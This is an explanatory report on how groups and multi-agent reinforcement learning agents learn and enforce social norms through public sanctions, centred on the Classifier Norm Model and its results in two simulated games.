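# How Agents Learn Social Norms from Public Punishment

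## Norms, sanctions and the problem of who punishes

A social norm is a group's shared view of which behaviour is approved and which is disapproved, upheld by ordinary members sanctioning one another. A sanction, or punishment, is an act by which one agent shows disapproval of another's behaviour and leaves the recipient worse off, such as a rebuke, a bad review or a refusal to trade. Anthropologists, economists and, more recently, AI researchers study how groups without police or courts develop and maintain norms, and how an outsider can learn those norms by seeing who gets punished and for what. The outsider may be a person, a simulated creature in a computer game or a language model, all of which this report calls agents.

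In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) count expressions of approval as sanctions too, though most research on norms deals with disapproval. An older literature on software agents, surveyed in *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014), separates conventions from "essential" norms. Driving on the right is a convention, and it needs no enforcement because nobody has a reason to do otherwise once everybody else does it. Carrying litter to a bin is an essential norm because each person would rather drop it on the spot, and sanctions matter most for norms of this kind.

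Complying with a norm and enforcing it are separate acts with separate burdens. A smoker who goes outside complies with the norm against smoking in restaurants, while a diner who asks a smoker to stop enforces it and risks a scene. Much of the difficulty with punishment by ordinary members comes from the burden on enforcers like the diner.

### Twenty tokens each

Groups need norms because shared projects typically fail in two ways. One is the free-rider problem, where each agent gains by leaving the shared work to others. The other is the start-up problem, where no agent gains by working towards a shared goal until enough others work towards it too. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, take both terms from the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver.

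A public goods game illustrates the free-rider problem. In one version, four players start with 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. Each token contributed therefore returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor, so the group gains 0.6 tokens overall while the contributor loses 0.6.

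If all four players contribute everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 tokens and each player receives 32, compared with the 20 each would have if nobody contributed. But if one player keeps her 20 tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, the pot grows from 60 to 96 and each player receives 24, which leaves her with 44 and the contributors with 24.

Changing one rule adds the start-up problem. Suppose the organiser pays out only if at least three players put in all their tokens, and otherwise confiscates the pot. A player who expects nobody else to contribute would lose 20 tokens by contributing. A player who expects exactly two others to contribute does better by joining them, ending with 24 tokens instead of 20. One who expects all three others to contribute again has a reason to free-ride, since contributing leaves them with 32 tokens and keeping their own leaves them with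 44. Having several possible projects makes coordination harder, because half the group may work on one and half on another and finish neither.

Under the original rule, players can now also see one another's contributions and punish. Each token spent on punishment removes three from its target. If the three contributors spend 2 tokens each on the free-rider, she loses 18 and ends with 26, which is less than the 32 she would have had by contributing. But if one of the three keeps his 2 tokens, she loses only 12 and ends with 32, the same as if she had contributed, so the punishment no longer deters her.

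| What happens | Fourth player | Other three players |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | 32 each |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 each |
| Fourth player free-rides, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 each |
| Fourth player free-rides, three punish | 26 | 22 each |
| Fourth player free-rides, two punish | 32 | 22 for each punisher, 24 for the one who abstains |

The player who did not punish finished 2 tokens ahead of the pair who did. Leaving punishment to others in this way is second-order free-riding. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) describes its effects over many generations. Cooperators who never punish benefit from the public good that punishers provide, do better than the punishers and gradually replace them. Ordinary free-riders can then return.

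The temptation to leave punishment to others depends on whether deterrence needs every punisher. In the game above it does, so a player who will meet the same free-rider again might well spend 2 tokens now to raise his own payoff from 24 to 32 next round. Harsher punishment makes each punisher less necessary. If the penalty rises to four tokens for each one spent, two punishers are enough to leave the free-rider with 28. Any one of the three can then stop without weakening deterrence, and all three have the same reason to be the one who stops.

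One obvious solution is to punish people who fail to punish. That costs tokens too, so somebody must also punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on forever. Henrich and Boyd accept the logic of the infinite version but say it "seems like a mathematical trick". In their own model, people tend to copy the majority as well as whatever earns more. When nearly everyone cooperates, only mistakes call for punishment, so punishers earn hardly less than non-punishers, and a slight tendency to copy the majority can be enough to keep them punishing. If people make one mistake in a hundred and spend 2 tokens to remove 6, as in the token game, the formula requires a weight of about 0.003 on copying the majority, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without any punishment, that weight would have to be above 0.5 to keep people contributing. The calculation assumes that cooperators and punishers are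 already common, so it explains how punishment lasts better than how it begins.

Other researchers think the problem shrinks once the models become more realistic. In the simulations of Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, agents punish some of the time instead of always, move between overlapping groups, and respond to punishment by contributing when the punisher is around. Punishment and cooperation then evolved together, even in sizeable groups. *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, a 2010 simulation study, finds that if agents deal mostly with their neighbours, cooperators who punish can cluster away from cooperators who do not, and eventually outcompete them. The same year, Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles published a model in which a lone punisher loses out but several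 acting together gain. Scientific American described it for general readers in *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*. Researchers still disagree about which of these models fits human history. The question is less pressing for artificial agents, since a designer can build in a motive to punish.

### Punishment can uphold almost anything

Solving the problem of who punishes does not guarantee that a group will cooperate. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) presents two models, which Krasnow and colleagues recount. In the first, punishers accept a loss to make free-riders cooperate. If they gain from this over time, the population settles into a mixture of cooperators who punish, cooperators who do not, and free-riders. In the second, punishers also punish cooperators who fail to punish, and punishment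 can then stabilise any behaviour, cooperative or not.

For example, suppose the group's rule in the token game is to burn 5 tokens before each round, and three players will each spend 2 tokens on punishing anyone who refuses. A player who refuses saves 5 tokens but loses 18 to the punishment. So everyone burns the tokens and is 5 tokens poorer, and nobody gains by being the first to stop.

Noblit and Hadfield (2023), in *Normative Conflict and Normative Change*, restate the result as a condition on costs. In its simplest form, for a group of *n* members who each impose a penalty *p* on anyone who breaks the norm, the norm is stable as long as

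*c* < (*n* − 1) × *p*

where *c* is what a member saves by breaking it. For contributing to the pot, *c* is 12 (the 20 tokens kept, less the 8 that would have come back) and the right-hand side is 18. For burning tokens, *c* is 5 and the right-hand side is still 18. By this measure the useless rule is the more secure of the two. What the group as a whole gains from the behaviour does not appear in the condition at all.

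A bad norm is also hard to replace from within. In Noblit and Hadfield's model, everyone else punishes a reformer who wants the group to follow a different rule, and the reformer bears a further loss by punishing them in turn. Noblit and Hadfield cite earlier work by Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd in which a better norm could not displace an established one even though every member would have been better off under it. Beyond models, *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) reports an experiment in which people's punishments supported destructive behaviour. Noblit and Hadfield still think that human groups generally have useful norms, so something besides punishment must select among them. The usual explanation is competition between groups, though Krasnow and colleagues, among others, doubt that it is necessary.

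When a group punishes a behavior, a learner gets good evidence that the group forbids it, but much weaker evidence that the behavior is harmful.

### Agreeing on what to punish

Because the threat of punishment can sustain many different behaviours, a group has to settle on one set of them. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes this as turning a cooperation problem into a coordination problem. It starts from the folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, under which threats to punish defectors can sustain any cooperative outcome when patient players meet repeatedly with no fixed end. Many different punishment schemes would work, but the players need to follow the same one.

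Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, work this out for a market with one seller and two buyers. The seller can cheat either buyer by skimping on an order, and no court will intervene. The buyers' only weapon is to refuse to buy in the next period. Say the price is 10, honest performance costs the seller 5, and the seller values next period's profit at nine tenths of today's. Over two periods, dealing honestly with both buyers earns the seller 19. Cheating one buyer and losing only that buyer's next order earns 19.5, so a lone boycott does not deter. Cheating one buyer and losing both next orders earns 15. In general, with price *P*, cost *c* and discount factor *δ*, the seller fears two boycotters but not one whenever

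*δP*/(1 + *δ*) < *c* < 2*δP*/(1 + 2*δ*)

A buyer therefore needs the other buyer's help, but the other buyer doesn't care how the seller treats anyone else. The two may also disagree about whether the seller did anything wrong. A late delivery that would ruin a firm with no stock may not matter to one with a full warehouse. Hadfield and Weingast assume that each buyer judges the seller by a private standard that others cannot reconstruct with reasonable effort. The buyers lack a "common logic", a public way of sorting conduct into wrongful and not wrongful. Village elders, a merchants' guild or a court could supply one without the power to enforce it.

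The buyers still need a reason to stop trading with a seller who has cheated someone else. In the model, they join a boycott to maintain the belief that wrongs will be punished. Because a boycott works only if both join, a buyer who stays out shows that joint punishment is finished, and from then on the seller can cheat either of them. This assumes that every participant is indispensable, which is more plausible for two buyers than for two thousand. Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an order can exist but do not establish how a group would arrive at one. In the groups of ten students that Baum and Richerson (2025) studied in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, the number of punishers also determined how effective punishment was.

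Many norms have no elders or court to declare them. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of drivers who honk at a car that will not let others merge. Nobody announced that rule, yet any regular driver could state it. A newcomer has to work out the classification from what people do, and who gets punished is an obvious source of evidence.

### Agents that learn from reward

Many artificial agents in this field learn by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, the learning algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's policy is the resulting rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. For such an agent, punishment is an event that lowers its reward, either immediately or by making later rewards rarer or slower to arrive.

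Researchers usually model a world shared by several agents as a Markov game. At each step, each agent sees part of the world's state and picks an action. The state and the combined actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. These rewards can differ between agents, so all the problems of the token game can reappear. They are harder to handle here because contributing is no longer a single choice. It may take a long sequence of movements, which the agent has to discover by accident before it can learn that they lead to a reward.

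Researchers can train such agents together or apart. In centralised training, the algorithm pools information from all the agents while they learn, even if each must act alone afterwards. One common design uses a shared "critic" that estimates future reward from every agent's observations. In decentralised training, each agent learns from its own experience. Vinitsky and colleagues note that fully separate learners usually fail at social dilemmas unless their environment happens to help. Most methods that succeed reliably without a separate phase of centralised training let the agents see one another's rewards or give rewards to one another. A few require each agent to have access to the others' policies.

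Sharing reward functions or policies is difficult outside a laboratory. Self-driving cars from rival companies use the same roads, and each company may treat its reward function as a trade secret or may have built it from customers' private data. An engineer may also want to change one car's reward function without disrupting every other car that relies on it. Sharing policies would mean giving competitors the driving software itself. Human drivers also use these roads, and they have no numerical rewards or policy to share.

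A driver who honks at a bad lane change tells everyone within earshot that somebody disapproved, without revealing anything else about the driver's goals. A one-star review does the same for a restaurant, though it comes days after the meal and reaches anyone who reads it. People and machines can use such signals in the same way. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore propose that otherwise separate learners share only public sanctions, meaning sanctions that every agent in the population can observe together with the situation in which they were given. For cars, they imagine a common database of honks and dashcam footage. Sarkar and colleagues object that real sanctions are often not public, and that an agent may see too few of them to learn much.

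### What a visible sanction does

When the three contributors punish the free-rider, she loses 18 tokens, which changes her incentives for next time. A player at the next table who watches this loses nothing, but he learns that people in this group punish a player who keeps her tokens, so he can adjust before making the same mistake. Changing the recipient's incentives and informing those who see the punishment are separate effects. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. For example, a fine that only the offender knows about changes her incentives without teaching bystanders anything.

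Krasnow and colleagues simulated only the private effect. Their agents cannot identify a punisher by watching them punish someone else. A free-rider learns who punishes only by being punished, and she then contributes only in groups that include that punisher, so every punisher has to teach every free-rider separately. When sanctions are public, the whole population can learn from one act of punishment, including agents who have never met the punisher. Other potential punishers learn from it too. In Hadfield and Weingast's market, a buyer who joins a boycott shows both the seller and the other buyer that the arrangement still holds.

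To learn a norm from a sanction, an observer has to recognise the act as disapproval and know what the target did. Recognising disapproval is not always easy, since drivers also honk to warn of danger. In the group that burns tokens, a player may have contributed 20 to the pot and been punished only for refusing to burn 5. An observer who saw the contribution and the punishment, but not the refusal, would wrongly conclude that the group disapproves of contributing.

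Observers can also learn from an agent's decision not to punish, provided they know it had a sanctioning opportunity, a moment when it could have punished another agent. A driver who sees a manoeuvre and could honk but stays silent gives some evidence that the manoeuvre is acceptable. Silence is weaker evidence than a honk, because second-order free-riders also stay silent.

Successful deterrence also gives an observer less evidence that a rule is being enforced. Once nearly everyone complies, as in Henrich and Boyd's model, people punish only the occasional mistake. A newcomer who joined the token-burners in a week without violations would see four people burn 5 tokens each and no one punish anybody, and could not tell whether the group was enforcing a rule or just had a habit.

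## The Classifier Norm Model: an agent that learns from public sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues proposed that separate learners should share only their public sanctions, and they built a working agent called the Classifier Norm Model (CNM). They described it in a 2021 preprint and published the final version in 2023. A CNM agent receives a record of what the other agents punish and learns to predict what they would punish. It also gets a small bonus for punishing what it predicts the others would punish. No norm exists when training starts, and the designers never specify one.

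*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still treats norms in much the same way, but in its simulated communities the researchers choose the rule in advance and every violation brings a sanction. CNM agents have no preset rule to discover. Other learners sanction them, and may do so for selfish reasons or by accident. A behaviour counts as a violation only because the group has punished similar behaviour before.

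### The public record

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agent in two simple video games. In one, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents eat berries of three colours and can replant a berry patch in a different colour. Berries of a colour grow faster when more patches have that colour, so the group does well by settling on one. But planting takes time that an agent could spend eating.

Any agent can zap another that stands within three squares in front of it. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark, which fades after 50 steps. If a second zap lands before then, the target loses 10 points and leaves the game for 25 steps. A berry is worth 1 point, or 2 if the agent prefers that variety, so the penalty equals the value of at least five berries.

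Formally, this is a Markov game with a public record attached. A sanctioning opportunity arises when an agent's zapper is ready to fire (it needs a short rest after each use) and another agent is in range. Each opportunity adds a pair (*c*, *z*) to the record. The context *c* is what the potential punisher could see just before it acted, and the label *z* is 1 if it zapped and 0 if it did not. For a stretch of play that runs from state *s*₀ to state *s*ₜ, the record is

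*B*(*s*₀, …, *s*ₜ) = {(*c*₁, *z*₁), (*c*₂, *z*₂), …, (*c*ₘ, *z*ₘ)}

where *m* is the number of opportunities. Every agent receives the whole record. In the traffic version of the idea, *c* would be the dashcam footage and *z* would show whether the driver honked.

The labels are crude measures of approval and disapproval. A 0 counts as approval even if the agent held back only because it had something better to do, and a 1 counts as disapproval even if the agent was just driving a rival away from a berry. The record also omits who fired. Six zaps from one agent look the same as one zap each from six agents, so one agent that punishes often can be mistaken for a consensus.

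Because the context is a single picture, the agent could not learn a norm whose violations left no visible trace. Whether an agent has been working is a fact about its past, so the designers made work visible. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted, and it may turn grey again when it eats, so a grey agent is usually a free-rider. Once a field was nearly all one colour, however, agents had little left to plant, and the group could mistake them for free-riders. Vinitsky and colleagues found that without a correction, agents learned to recolour berries rapidly just to keep their own colour. The designers therefore made colours last longer as the field became more uniform.

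### Learning what the group punishes

Each agent has its own classifier, a neural network that takes a context *c* and outputs a number between 0 and 1. This number, *ψ*(*c*), is meant to be the probability that a zap will follow. The agents never exchange classifiers, but each trains its own on the same record, which pushes the classifiers towards the same answers.

The main text of the paper gives a standard training target, the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all *m* opportunities:

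*L* = −(1/*m*) Σ [*z* log *ψ*(*c*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *ψ*(*c*))]

Training adjusts the network to make *L* small. Only one of the two terms applies to each event. When the classifier outputs 0.9, the event adds 0.11 to the sum if a zap follows and 2.30 if not. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss. For any kind of context, the loss is lowest when the output equals the fraction of times that a zap followed.

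That would be a problem for the CNM, because the agent treats a context as disapproved only when the output is at least 0.5. In an invented example, agents have 1,000 sanctioning opportunities, 200 with idle targets and 800 with working ones. They zap 6 of the idle targets and 4 of the workers. The best outputs under this loss are 0.03 for idle targets and 0.005 for workers. Both are far below 0.5, so the agent would conclude that the group approves of everything, and its prediction of no zap would be right 990 times out of 1,000. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2024) explain in *Sharp Error Bounds for Imbalanced Classification* that this is typical when one class is rare, because mistakes about the rare class add almost nothing to the total error and a classifier can score well by always predicting the common one.

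The paper's appendix describes a different loss, which avoids this. The agents' experience arrives in segments of 100 steps, and with sixteen agents a batch can contain up to 1,600 opportunities. From these the training procedure draws 32 punished events and 1,024 unpunished ones, then averages each group separately:

*L* = −(1/32) Σ log *ψ*(*c*) − (1/1024) Σ log(1 − *ψ*(*c*))

The first sum is over the punished events and the second is over the unpunished ones. A punished event now has 32 times the weight of an unpunished one. The version of the formula in the appendix omits the minus signs, which a loss needs if training is to minimise it, and multiplies the whole expression by a constant that sets the speed of learning.

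To see what this does to the output, let *a* be the share of all punished events that involve a particular context, and *b* the share of all unpunished events that involve it. If the classifier outputs *y* for that context, the context contributes

−*a* log *y* − *b* log(1 − *y*)

to the loss. The slope of this expression is −*a*/*y* + *b*/(1 − *y*), which is zero when *y* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, use the same result for a network that learns to tell real data from artificial data. In the invented example it gives:

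| | Idle targets | Working targets |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 200 | 800 |
| Zaps | 6 | 4 |
| Raw punishment rate | 3% | 0.5% |
| Share of the 10 punished events (*a*) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of the 990 unpunished events (*b*) | 0.196 | 0.804 |
| Classifier output, *a*/(*a* + *b*) | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The output is at least 0.5 when *a* is at least as large as *b*, meaning that the context is at least as common among punished events as among unpunished ones. This happens when agents punish in that context at least as often as they punish on average, which is 1% of the time in this example. The classifier therefore marks idleness as disapproved, even though only 3% of encounters with idle agents end in a zap. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin give the same cutoff for the classifier that makes the fewest errors when both classes count equally.

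This makes the CNM less vulnerable to second-order free-riders than one might expect. Suppose half of the punishment disappears because some agents leave it to others, so only 3 idle targets and 2 workers get zapped. The outputs barely change from about 0.75 and 0.33. A drop in punishment that affects every context equally cancels out because only the comparison between contexts matters.

The same comparison can also indicate disapproval where there is none. If ten zaps landed at random on those 1,000 opportunities, three or more would hit idle agents about a third of the time, and three are enough to bring the output for idleness to 0.60. Real training uses far more than ten zaps, so such accidents should mostly average out. But a persistent quirk in how half-trained agents move and fire would not average out, and the classifier would learn it as a rule.

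The classifier also cannot represent a group that disapproves of both idleness and work, or of neither. If agents zapped idle targets 40% of the time and workers 50% of the time, the classifier would label idleness as approved because its rate is below the average, even though the group often punishes it.

### A bonus for joining in

Knowing what the group punishes does not by itself give an agent a reason to punish it. The designers supply one through a pseudoreward, a reward that they add inside the agent and that the game does not pay. For an agent that observes *o* and takes action *a*, the pseudoreward is:

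- +*α* if it zaps another agent and *ψ*(*o*) is 0.5 or more
- −*β* if it zaps another agent and *ψ*(*o*) is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not zap

In Allelopathic Harvest, *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.4, so an agent from the invented example would gain 0.2 points for zapping an idle agent and lose 0.4 for zapping a worker. If it zapped without regard to the target, it would lose an average of 0.28 points per zap, since four targets in five are workers. The classifier's confidence doesn't affect the size of the bonus, so an output of 0.51 earns the same bonus as one of 0.99.

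Vinitsky and colleagues chose these values after some trial and error. In every combination they list from that tuning, the penalty for punishing out of step was twice the bonus for punishing in step. The size of the penalty relative to the food reward also matters. An agent that zaps a worker out of the way to reach an ordinary berry loses 0.4 and gains 1, so the zap can still be worthwhile. In the second game, where agents clean up pollution so that apples will grow, *β* is 2 and an apple is worth only 1, so the same selfish zap is no longer worthwhile. Because *α* is 1 in that game, zapping a disapproved agent earns as much as eating an apple.

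The pseudoreward removes the usual incentive to leave punishment to others. A CNM agent gains from punishing the behavior its group punishes and loses only time, since it cannot move and zap in the same step. No agent has to punish the non-punishers, because the designers reward enforcement directly.

### How the agent uses its prediction

The agent's policy is a separate neural network. It receives the current picture, a small coloured image centred roughly on the agent and showing nine squares ahead, one behind and five to each side. It also has a memory of what it has seen and done. The classifier's verdict on the scene enters just before this memory, as a yes or no rather than as a probability. In symbols, the policy chooses its action with probability

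*π*(*aₜ* | *o*₀, …, *oₜ*, *a*₀, …, *aₜ*₋₁, *pₜ*)

where *pₜ* is 1 if *ψ*(*oₜ*) ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The agent does not have to work out from scratch which targets will earn the bonus. It has to learn what to do with the answer, such as when a disapproved agent is close enough to hit and whether a nearby berry is the better use of the next step.

The classifier learns from the public record, and the policy learns from reward. The two share no layers, and the designers block training signals from passing from the policy back into the classifier. If the policy could change the classifier to increase its reward, an agent might come to predict that the group disapproves of whomever it wants to zap.

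That reward is the sum of the game's own reward and the pseudoreward, with later amounts discounted by 1% per step. Apart from the public record, training is fully decentralised. Each agent uses a standard method that adjusts its policy towards actions that turn out better than it expected.

The classifier judges the scene in front of a potential punisher, and the agent applies it to its own view, so it predicts disapproval of other agents' behavior rather than the agent's own. Suppose an idle agent receives the record of another idle agent being zapped. Its classifier becomes more likely to mark idle agents as disapproved, and the agent becomes more likely to zap them. The pseudoreward gives it no reason to start working. It has a reason only once others begin zapping it and it loses time and points, whereas a human bystander might start working sooner. Public information therefore increases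 compliance indirectly, through better coordinated enforcement.

### From a weak tendency to a rule

Together, these pieces produce what Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. Early in training, agents zap more or less at random, but some kinds of target usually receive slightly more zaps than others. With the balanced loss, that slight difference is enough for a classifier to judge which targets to punish. Since all agents train on the same record, most should reach much the same judgment, and the pseudoreward then gives them all an incentive to act on it.

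After a period of learning in the invented example, the agents zap idle targets in 60 of 200 opportunities and workers in 1 of 800. An idle agent's chance of being zapped in an encounter has risen from 3% to 30%. Training on this new record moves the classifiers' outputs from 0.75 to 0.87 for idleness and from 0.33 to 0.02 for work. The verdicts are the same as before, but agents act on them more often, so ordinary reward learning now pushes agents strongly away from idleness.

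The process would run just as well in the other direction if the two columns of the first table were swapped. If workers initially drew more than their share of zaps, perhaps because planting kept them in the open, the classifiers would mark work as disapproved and the agents would earn bonuses for suppressing it. Nothing in the process tests whether the emerging rule helps anyone. This is a concrete version of the older theoretical result that punishment can sustain almost any behavior.

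There may still be a bias towards useful rules. Agents have a selfish reason to zap competitors near food, and idle agents probably spend more time there than agents busy planting. Selfish zaps would then hit free-riders more often, and the classifiers would learn that pattern. This mechanism is a guess. Vinitsky and colleagues say they cannot fully explain how the architecture selects one outcome over another, and they acknowledge that in some games it might select only harmful or unfair norms.

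### Why the classifier has to stop learning

The designers set the classifier's learning rate to zero after 100 million steps in Allelopathic Harvest and 50 million in the cleaning game, according to the appendix. They chose these points by running the agents without freezing the classifier and noting when its accuracy, averaged over punished and unpunished events, rose above 90%. Once the classifier is frozen, each agent's idea of what the group forbids stays fixed, but its policy keeps learning and its behaviour can still drift.

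Vinitsky and colleagues give two possible reasons why the freeze is needed. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network tends to lose an old skill when new training data no longer exercise it. Once punishment has driven idle agents out of the population, the classifier sees no new examples of them being zapped and may forget that idleness is punished. Idleness could then return unpunished. The other reason is that agents still occasionally fire stray shots. If only workers are left, those shots all hit workers, and the classifier may start to recommend punishing work.

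A simple example shows how the balanced loss can create this second danger. Suppose all 1,000 opportunities now involve identical workers and the agents zap 4 of them by accident. Workers make up all of the punished events and all of the unpunished ones, so *a* and *b* are both 1 and the ideal output is exactly 0.5, which is just enough to count as disapproved. An accidental punishment rate of 0.4% would therefore put every worker at the threshold for being treated as acceptable to punish. In practice workers differ, so the classifier would more likely single out those that happened to be hit by accident slightly more often.

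Freezing the classifiers avoids both problems but has considerable drawbacks. The group can no longer learn from its public sanctions that the norm has changed. A self-driving car, for example, should probably keep learning from other drivers' honks. Freezing also requires someone outside the group to decide when the classifiers have learned enough.

### What the designers built in

The agents learn the content of the norm, including which contexts the group will treat as violations. They also learn to enforce it and to avoid behaviour that gets them zapped. Unlike some other researchers, CNM's designers do not write the forbidden act into the game by hand.

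But the designers built the motive to punish with the group into the pseudoreward, so the agents do not learn it. The designers also set the penalty attached to that motive and decided that a zap counts as a sanction, that every agent sees every sanction, that idleness shows as grey, and when to stop training the classifier. An experiment with CNM agents can therefore show what follows once a population has this motive, but not where the motive comes from, which the evolutionary models explained in different ways.

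*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) likewise distinguishes sanctions as evidence of a norm from sanctions as a motive to comply. In the CNM, the classifier learns from the evidence, the damage from a zap gives agents a motive to comply, and the designers added the motive to enforce. An agent with only the classifier could predict the group's punishments accurately without having any motive to comply or enforce.

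In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped to design the CNM, object to its reliance on numerical rewards. They now place it among theories in which the modeller must specify rewards from outside. They argue that small changes in the ordering of those rewards can alter the results dramatically, and that in real life it is rarely clear what the numbers should be. The two values of *β* illustrate this sensitivity. At 0.4 an agent can profit by zapping a worker for one berry, but at 2 it cannot profit by doing so for one apple.

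Their alternative starts from agents that resemble language models and act by continuing a pattern, roughly by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this. A sanction adds to the context of anyone who sees it or hears about it, making the disapproved action a less likely continuation. For example, telling a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully may change what the friend considers acceptable, even though it does nothing to the prime minister. On this account, a bystander's own conduct can change without anyone threatening her, which the CNM's pseudoreward leaves out. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population of such agents would adopt its norms by observing sanctions.

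## What happened when groups of these agents learned together

Vinitsky and colleagues trained groups of CNM agents from scratch in two games and compared them with groups of ordinary learners, which could also zap one another but had no classifier or pseudoreward. In both games, the CNM groups agreed more closely on what to work towards and earned more in total. But some CNM groups agreed on a crop that no agent in the group preferred.

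### Sixteen agents and three colours of berry

The field in Allelopathic Harvest has 384 berry patches, and at the start of an episode roughly a third are red, a third green and a third blue. Eight of the sixteen agents prefer red, eight prefer green and none prefer blue. At each step, an empty patch grows a berry with probability 0.0000025 × *c*, where *c* is the number of patches of the same colour. Together, the patches of one colour therefore produce about 0.0000025 × *c*² berries per step, so doubling the number of patches of a colour quadruples its harvest.

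The table gives the harvest this rule implies for several fields, assuming agents eat each berry as soon as it grows and every agent gets an equal share of each colour.

| Field | Berries per 1,000 steps | Points for the group |
|---|---|---|
| One third of each colour | 123 | 164 |
| Half red, a quarter each green and blue | 138 | 196 |
| 80% red, 10% each green and blue | 243 | 363 |
| All red, or all green | 369 | 553 |
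| All blue | 369 | 369 |

A field that is half red produces only an eighth more berries than one split evenly among the colours. Most of the gain comes when the field is nearly all one colour.

This makes the start-up problem severe. When the field is split evenly among the three colours, the first agent to turn a red patch green raises the group's harvest by one berry every 200,000 steps. An episode lasts 2,000 steps in the standard version of the game, which is part of a large collection of multi-agent test games described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022). Once 300 patches are green and the other two colours share the rest, converting one more red patch adds a berry about every 770 steps. By then the main obstacle is free-riding, because the planter can expect to eat only one in sixteen of the extra berries.

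Köster, McKee and colleagues had studied both problems in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), using an earlier version of the game with 24 ordinary learners and five colours. When all the agents liked the same colour, they still stopped finding it worthwhile to plant once the leading colour covered about 58% of the field. When four equal groups each liked a different colour, they kept replanting one another's berries and earned even less. Agreement came more easily when one taste was clearly the most common. In a long run where 11 of the 24 preferred red, the agents that preferred blue, and later those that preferred yellow, learned to plant red against their own taste. In Vinitsky and colleagues' version, the agents are split evenly between red and green, so neither taste is more common.

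Köster and colleagues also tried starting every episode with an all-yellow field. The agents soon learned to leave it alone, neither planting nor zapping, even though most of them preferred another colour. A field that is already a single colour therefore needs no enforcement. The difficulty is making it a single colour, and some agents have to do that planting again in every ordinary episode because each one begins with a mixed field.

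### Two kinds of pollution

In the second game, Clean Up with a start-up problem, agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. The world also contains two kinds of pollution, and the bigger the difference between their amounts, the faster apples grow. If the agents clean both kinds equally, no apples grow, so a group whose members each clean whatever is nearest may end up with no apples. Pollution also returns to cleaned tiles, so the agents have to keep cleaning.

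That description comes from the main text of the paper. The appendix prints a formula for apple growth that does not match it:

0.05 × (1 − 0.25 × [*x*(1 − *x*)]¹⁰)

Here *x* is the first kind's share of the remaining pollution. The product *x*(1 − *x*) is never more than 0.25, and 0.25 to the tenth power is about one in a million. Under this formula, apples would grow at almost exactly 5% per step no matter what anyone cleaned, so nobody would have a reason to clean. The factor of 0.25 may be in the wrong place. Dividing *x*(1 − *x*) by 0.25 before taking the tenth power would stop growth when the remaining pollution is evenly split between the two kinds, as the main text describes.

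### Colours that give free-riders away

In both games, an agent shows the colour of its latest work until eating turns it grey. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent turns grey with probability 1 − *m* each time it eats a berry, where *m* is the most common berry colour's share of the field. In the cleaning game, an agent turns grey when it eats its twenty-first apple in a row. Vinitsky and colleagues compare these marks to chocolate on the face of a child who has stolen a cookie, which reveals the theft even to someone who didn't see it.

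The marks make free-riding easy to spot, but an agent can avoid turning grey without planting often. After planting, an agent can eat an average of 1.5 berries before it turns grey if the colours cover equal shares of the field, and ten if one colour covers 90% of it. A group that punishes grey agents can therefore make everyone plant occasionally, but it cannot distinguish an agent that plants constantly from one that plants once every ten berries.

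Nearly all of the punishment comes from the second hit, which makes the target lose 10 points. Even in a field of a single colour, an average agent eats only about one berry every 43 steps, so it misses roughly half a berry during the 25-step freeze after a first hit. One agent could deliver both hits, since a frozen target cannot run away and, in Agapiou and colleagues' version, the zapper is ready again after four steps.

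### More food, but no fewer punishments

Vinitsky and colleagues ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times with CNM agents and 20 times with ordinary learners, and the cleaning game 10 times with each. They first checked whether the classifiers could predict the group's punishments. The classifiers' accuracy, again averaged over punished and unpunished events, rose quickly and stayed fairly high after the classifiers stopped learning. A classifier that never predicted a zap would score 50% on this measure.

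Some of this accuracy is self-fulfilling, because the pseudoreward rewards agents for zapping as the classifier predicts. But a classifier was also accurate when it trained in the background without influencing any agent, so ordinary agents' zaps must already follow a pattern that is visible in a single picture. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the pattern was simple, such as zapping an agent that might compete for a visible berry, or zapping agents of a particular colour. If agents were zapping competitors, the norm began as selfish behaviour, which the pseudoreward then turned into a rule.

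The CNM groups had higher collective returns in both games. These totals include the points agents lose to zaps and exclude the pseudoreward, so the gain comes from berries and apples. In Allelopathic Harvest, the leading colour covered more than half of the field on average during the second half of an episode. In the cleaning game, the groups favoured one kind of pollution over the other.

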